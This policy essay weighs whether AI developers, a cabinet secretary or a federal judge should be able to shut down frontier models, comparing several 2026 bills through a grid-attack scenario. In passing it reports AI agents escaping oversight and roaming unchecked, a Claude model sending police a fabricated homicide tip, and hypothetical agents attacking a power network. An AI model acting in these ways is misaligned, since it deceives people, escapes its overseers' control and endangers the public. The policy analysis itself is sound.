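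The legal argument is strongest for the model's weights, but Anthropic's customers never receive those. Commerce could argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to carry out cyberattacks, but that would not obviously justify blocking every answer to every foreigner. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that the rules were built around the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another, whereas a hosted model is continuously available.

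A court might therefore have rejected at least part of the order. But Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the government was able to suspend two models for eighteen days without having to win in court.

Rozenshtein is mainly concerned that Washington can treat frontier models as assets to "switch on and off" although Congress has set no standard for doing so. He wants Congress to create a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) also calls for a standard way to evaluate security risks and for proportionate remedies. Both arguments complicate Lieu's complaint about a lack of tools, since the government had a very powerful tool in June.

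The House kill switch bill would still let the government use export controls for this purpose. A law meant to make government action predictable would also have to limit that use.

The June order illustrates why Frazier and Klaassen call it "dangerously unclear" who triggers a kill switch, what it shuts off and when. Commerce triggered the shutdown with a letter that the public has never seen. The order covered foreigners' access but ended everyone's, and the government never published the level of risk it thought justified the shutdown.

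### Leaving the decision to companies

Kennedy would let the developer decide, and the June episode gives his position some support. Anthropic knew how its safeguards worked and had tested them for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations. It also monitored use of Fable 5 to detect and stop successful attacks. A developer with that knowledge can often block one technique or suspend one account, while an official who knows less might order a much broader shutdown.

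Companies can also act faster than officials, and some people distrust the government's motives. Ranjith Raghunath of the technology firm CX Data Labs said in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* that the administration was using regulation "as a cudgel" against Anthropic. Raghunath concluded that companies were the best place to regulate AI, despite the arrangement's flaws.

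The biggest flaw in letting the company decide is that a shutdown costs it money. Anthropic said the commercial model at issue in June was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Sacks accused the company of putting continued sales of the model ahead of safety. Even if that was unfair, a company that expects to lose customers in a shutdown has a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence in its own favour.

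Competition gives a company another reason not to withdraw its own model. Anthropic's best argument against the order was that rival models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 voluntarily would have lost Anthropic customers and removed little danger, since an attacker could have used another model. Each of its rivals could have reasoned the same way. A government, unlike any single company, can require all of them to act at once.

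Companies can also be slow to notice a problem. OpenAI's agents roamed the internet "unchecked for four days" in July, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). In a smaller incident, one of Anthropic's Claude models sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during a test. Police called the company's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

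Companies could also be too quick to shut down their AI. The Washington Examiner's *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch* argues that the government must be able to stop any AI that a military mission depends on, and also to keep it running if the relationship with the supplier breaks down. Press accounts of Kennedy's bill describe no limit on when a developer may cut off its customers. Contracts can set such limits, but most customers have much less bargaining power than the Pentagon.

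### Giving the decision to the government

Government officials lose no sales when they suspend a model. They may also have intelligence that the developer lacks, and they are supposed to consider harm to people who never bought the product. Mike Litvinenko, the head of the technology company Eximion, told TechRound that developers should keep their own emergency stop but a public body should have formal authority over shutdowns. He wanted that body to have technical expertise, a clear standard of evidence and oversight by the courts. In June, the Commerce Department acted without a published standard or prior approval from a court.

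The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that every AI model has vulnerabilities, as all software does. It asked whether the government now had a kill switch it could use whenever someone reported one, "regardless of who makes the claim". A high enough threshold for a shutdown would largely answer this objection, since most vulnerabilities pose no risk of catastrophe. Deciding whose claims to trust is harder. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate, since it invests in Anthropic and sells it computing. A report from a direct competitor would deserve more suspicion, and officials would need a way to check it quickly.

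The danger of political abuse is more serious, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the main evidence for it. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which can shut a firm out of defence work. Andrellos Mitchell, a lawyer and policy analyst, told TechRound that the designation followed Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons. Mitchell said the law behind it had historically applied to companies such as Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment. A federal judge found that the designation was probably illegal retaliation under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

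The case was still in court when Commerce sent its letter in June. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

None of this proves that Commerce was retaliating. Commerce is a different department, was responding to a report from a company with a stake in Anthropic's success, and lifted the controls in less than three weeks. But the suspicion was reasonable, and the government could have addressed it by publishing the standard it used and explaining why competing models passed.

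A shutdown power could do damage even if nobody used it. A developer that refused to let the military use its model in a certain way would have to consider that an official might later cite safety to suspend its products. It might give in before there was any order for a court to review. A kill switch law therefore needs rules that let officials act quickly on safety concerns but make it hard for them to invent one to retaliate against a developer.

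### Anthropic's draft bill

Shortly before Commerce suspended Anthropic's models, the company had called for the government to have the power to stop AI models. Its framework, published on June 10, would let the government block or delay deployments posing catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). Developers would answer to an agency "with the authority to act on the results" of safety tests (Anthropic, 2026). In an essay that month, Dario Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

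On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block the release or use of a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

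Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to issue the order, and the draft would prohibit any other agency or official from suspending a model. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who test models under the bill. Courts often give some weight to an agency's technical findings, but under this draft a judge who might know little about AI would have to choose between the government's experts and the developer's without presuming that either side is right.

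The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. The judge would still have to address that harm, because an order requires a finding of imminent risk. But listing only the harms of an order could favor the developer in a close case, and Congress could easily correct this by telling the judge to consider both.

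The evaluators might not be much of a check. They would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and the company they evaluated could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. A developer could then meet its legal duties by hiring an evaluator that was unlikely to find anything.

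The draft would probably not have let the government stop OpenAI's agents in July. Politico noted that none of the summer's known incidents appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Commerce could have argued that worse was imminent, but it would have needed evidence of harm far beyond what the agents did to Hugging Face. The narrow jailbreak in June would have been an even weaker case. The draft would have protected Anthropic from an order like the one it had just received, and Hashim thinks that experience shaped the draft.

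Anthropic told Politico that the draft represented the proposals it had been making since June. The leaked text shares the framework's basic idea that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but an agency that can act on test results has more power than one that must first convince a judge. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company would revise the language overriding state laws and suggested that future proposals would address some other complaints. No member of Congress appears to have introduced the draft.

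### Three standards in one emergency

Kennedy's bill, the House bill and Anthropic's draft would each give the shutdown decision to someone different. A developer could still choose to shut down its own model under any of them.

| | Kennedy's bill | House bill | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can require a shutdown | Nobody outside the company | The homeland security secretary | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
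| What they must find | No test reported | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Whether they can act before an incident | The company can | No | Yes |
| When a court gets involved | No role reported | After the order, if the company appeals | Before the order |

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday an electricity company finds AI agents inside its control network. They all run on one developer's model, which earns $20 million a day and which many hospitals use. The agents have stolen passwords but have not cut off anyone's power. Government engineers think the agents could black out a large region by 9 a.m. on Wednesday. The developer blames a criminal customer and suspends that account, but by noon more agents have appeared under other accounts.

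Under Kennedy's bill, the developer could stop the model within minutes. It could also keep suspending accounts one at a time, since a full shutdown would cost it $20 million a day and other people would suffer most of the harm from a blackout. If one criminal is responsible, this cautious response spares the hospitals an outage. If not, the developer may waste the two days available, and nobody could overrule it under the bill. A less scrupulous developer could also cut off a customer over a commercial dispute and call it a safety measure.

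Under the House bill, the homeland security secretary would have to consult other officials and decide whether a covered incident had occurred before ordering a shutdown. If the agents had chosen their target themselves, they would be pursuing an unintended goal, and the secretary could issue the order on Monday afternoon. If a criminal had chosen the target, the developer could argue that the model was following its operator's instructions and that nobody had yet died. The secretary could still issue the order, and the developer could make that argument on appeal.

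If the developer petitioned on Monday evening, the secretary would have until Saturday evening to answer. By then the developer could have lost $100 million, even if disabling the model's internet tools would have been enough. The bill requires the order to be proportionate, but the secretary would also be the first to judge whether it is. A secretary with a grudge could also exploit the bill's loose definition of loss of control. The order would have no expiry date, so the developer would need the secretary or a court to end it.

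Anthropic's draft would make such an order much harder to abuse, but Commerce's lawyers would need time to collect evidence from the electricity company and the developer, then show that a blackout was imminent and likely to pass the threshold for deaths or damage. If they filed on Tuesday morning and the judge ruled at 5 p.m., the order would arrive 32 hours after the discovery and 16 hours before the predicted blackout. If the judge gave the developer one more day to respond, the order would come after the predicted blackout. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk, which is longer than the 48 hours between the discovery and the predicted blackout.

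The developer would also have some opportunity for abuse, because it would hold many of the records Commerce needed and could gain time by disputing what they meant. A judge can rule on an emergency request within hours, but may hesitate to disconnect hospitals based on evidence that only one side has had time to study.

The comparison changes if a tester discovers on the previous Friday that the model can break into power networks, before any agent has done so. The homeland security secretary could not issue an order, because no covered incident has occurred. Commerce could go to court under Anthropic's draft, but might struggle to show that an attack was imminent. Kennedy's bill would not require the developer to fix the problem.

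The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would instead let the commerce secretary issue a provisional order for up to 45 days to deal with an imminent catastrophic risk, followed by renewable orders of up to 90 days. This would be fast enough for the Monday emergency and could allow action before an attack. But no court could halt the provisional order before a final one replaced it, so a suspension as long as June's could begin and end without a judge reviewing it.

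A shorter limit would reduce that danger. If an official's order expired after three days unless a judge extended it, the government could stop the model on Monday but would have to defend the decision by Thursday. The agents would already be stopped when the judge heard the evidence, and a developer facing a retaliatory order would wait days instead of weeks for a hearing.
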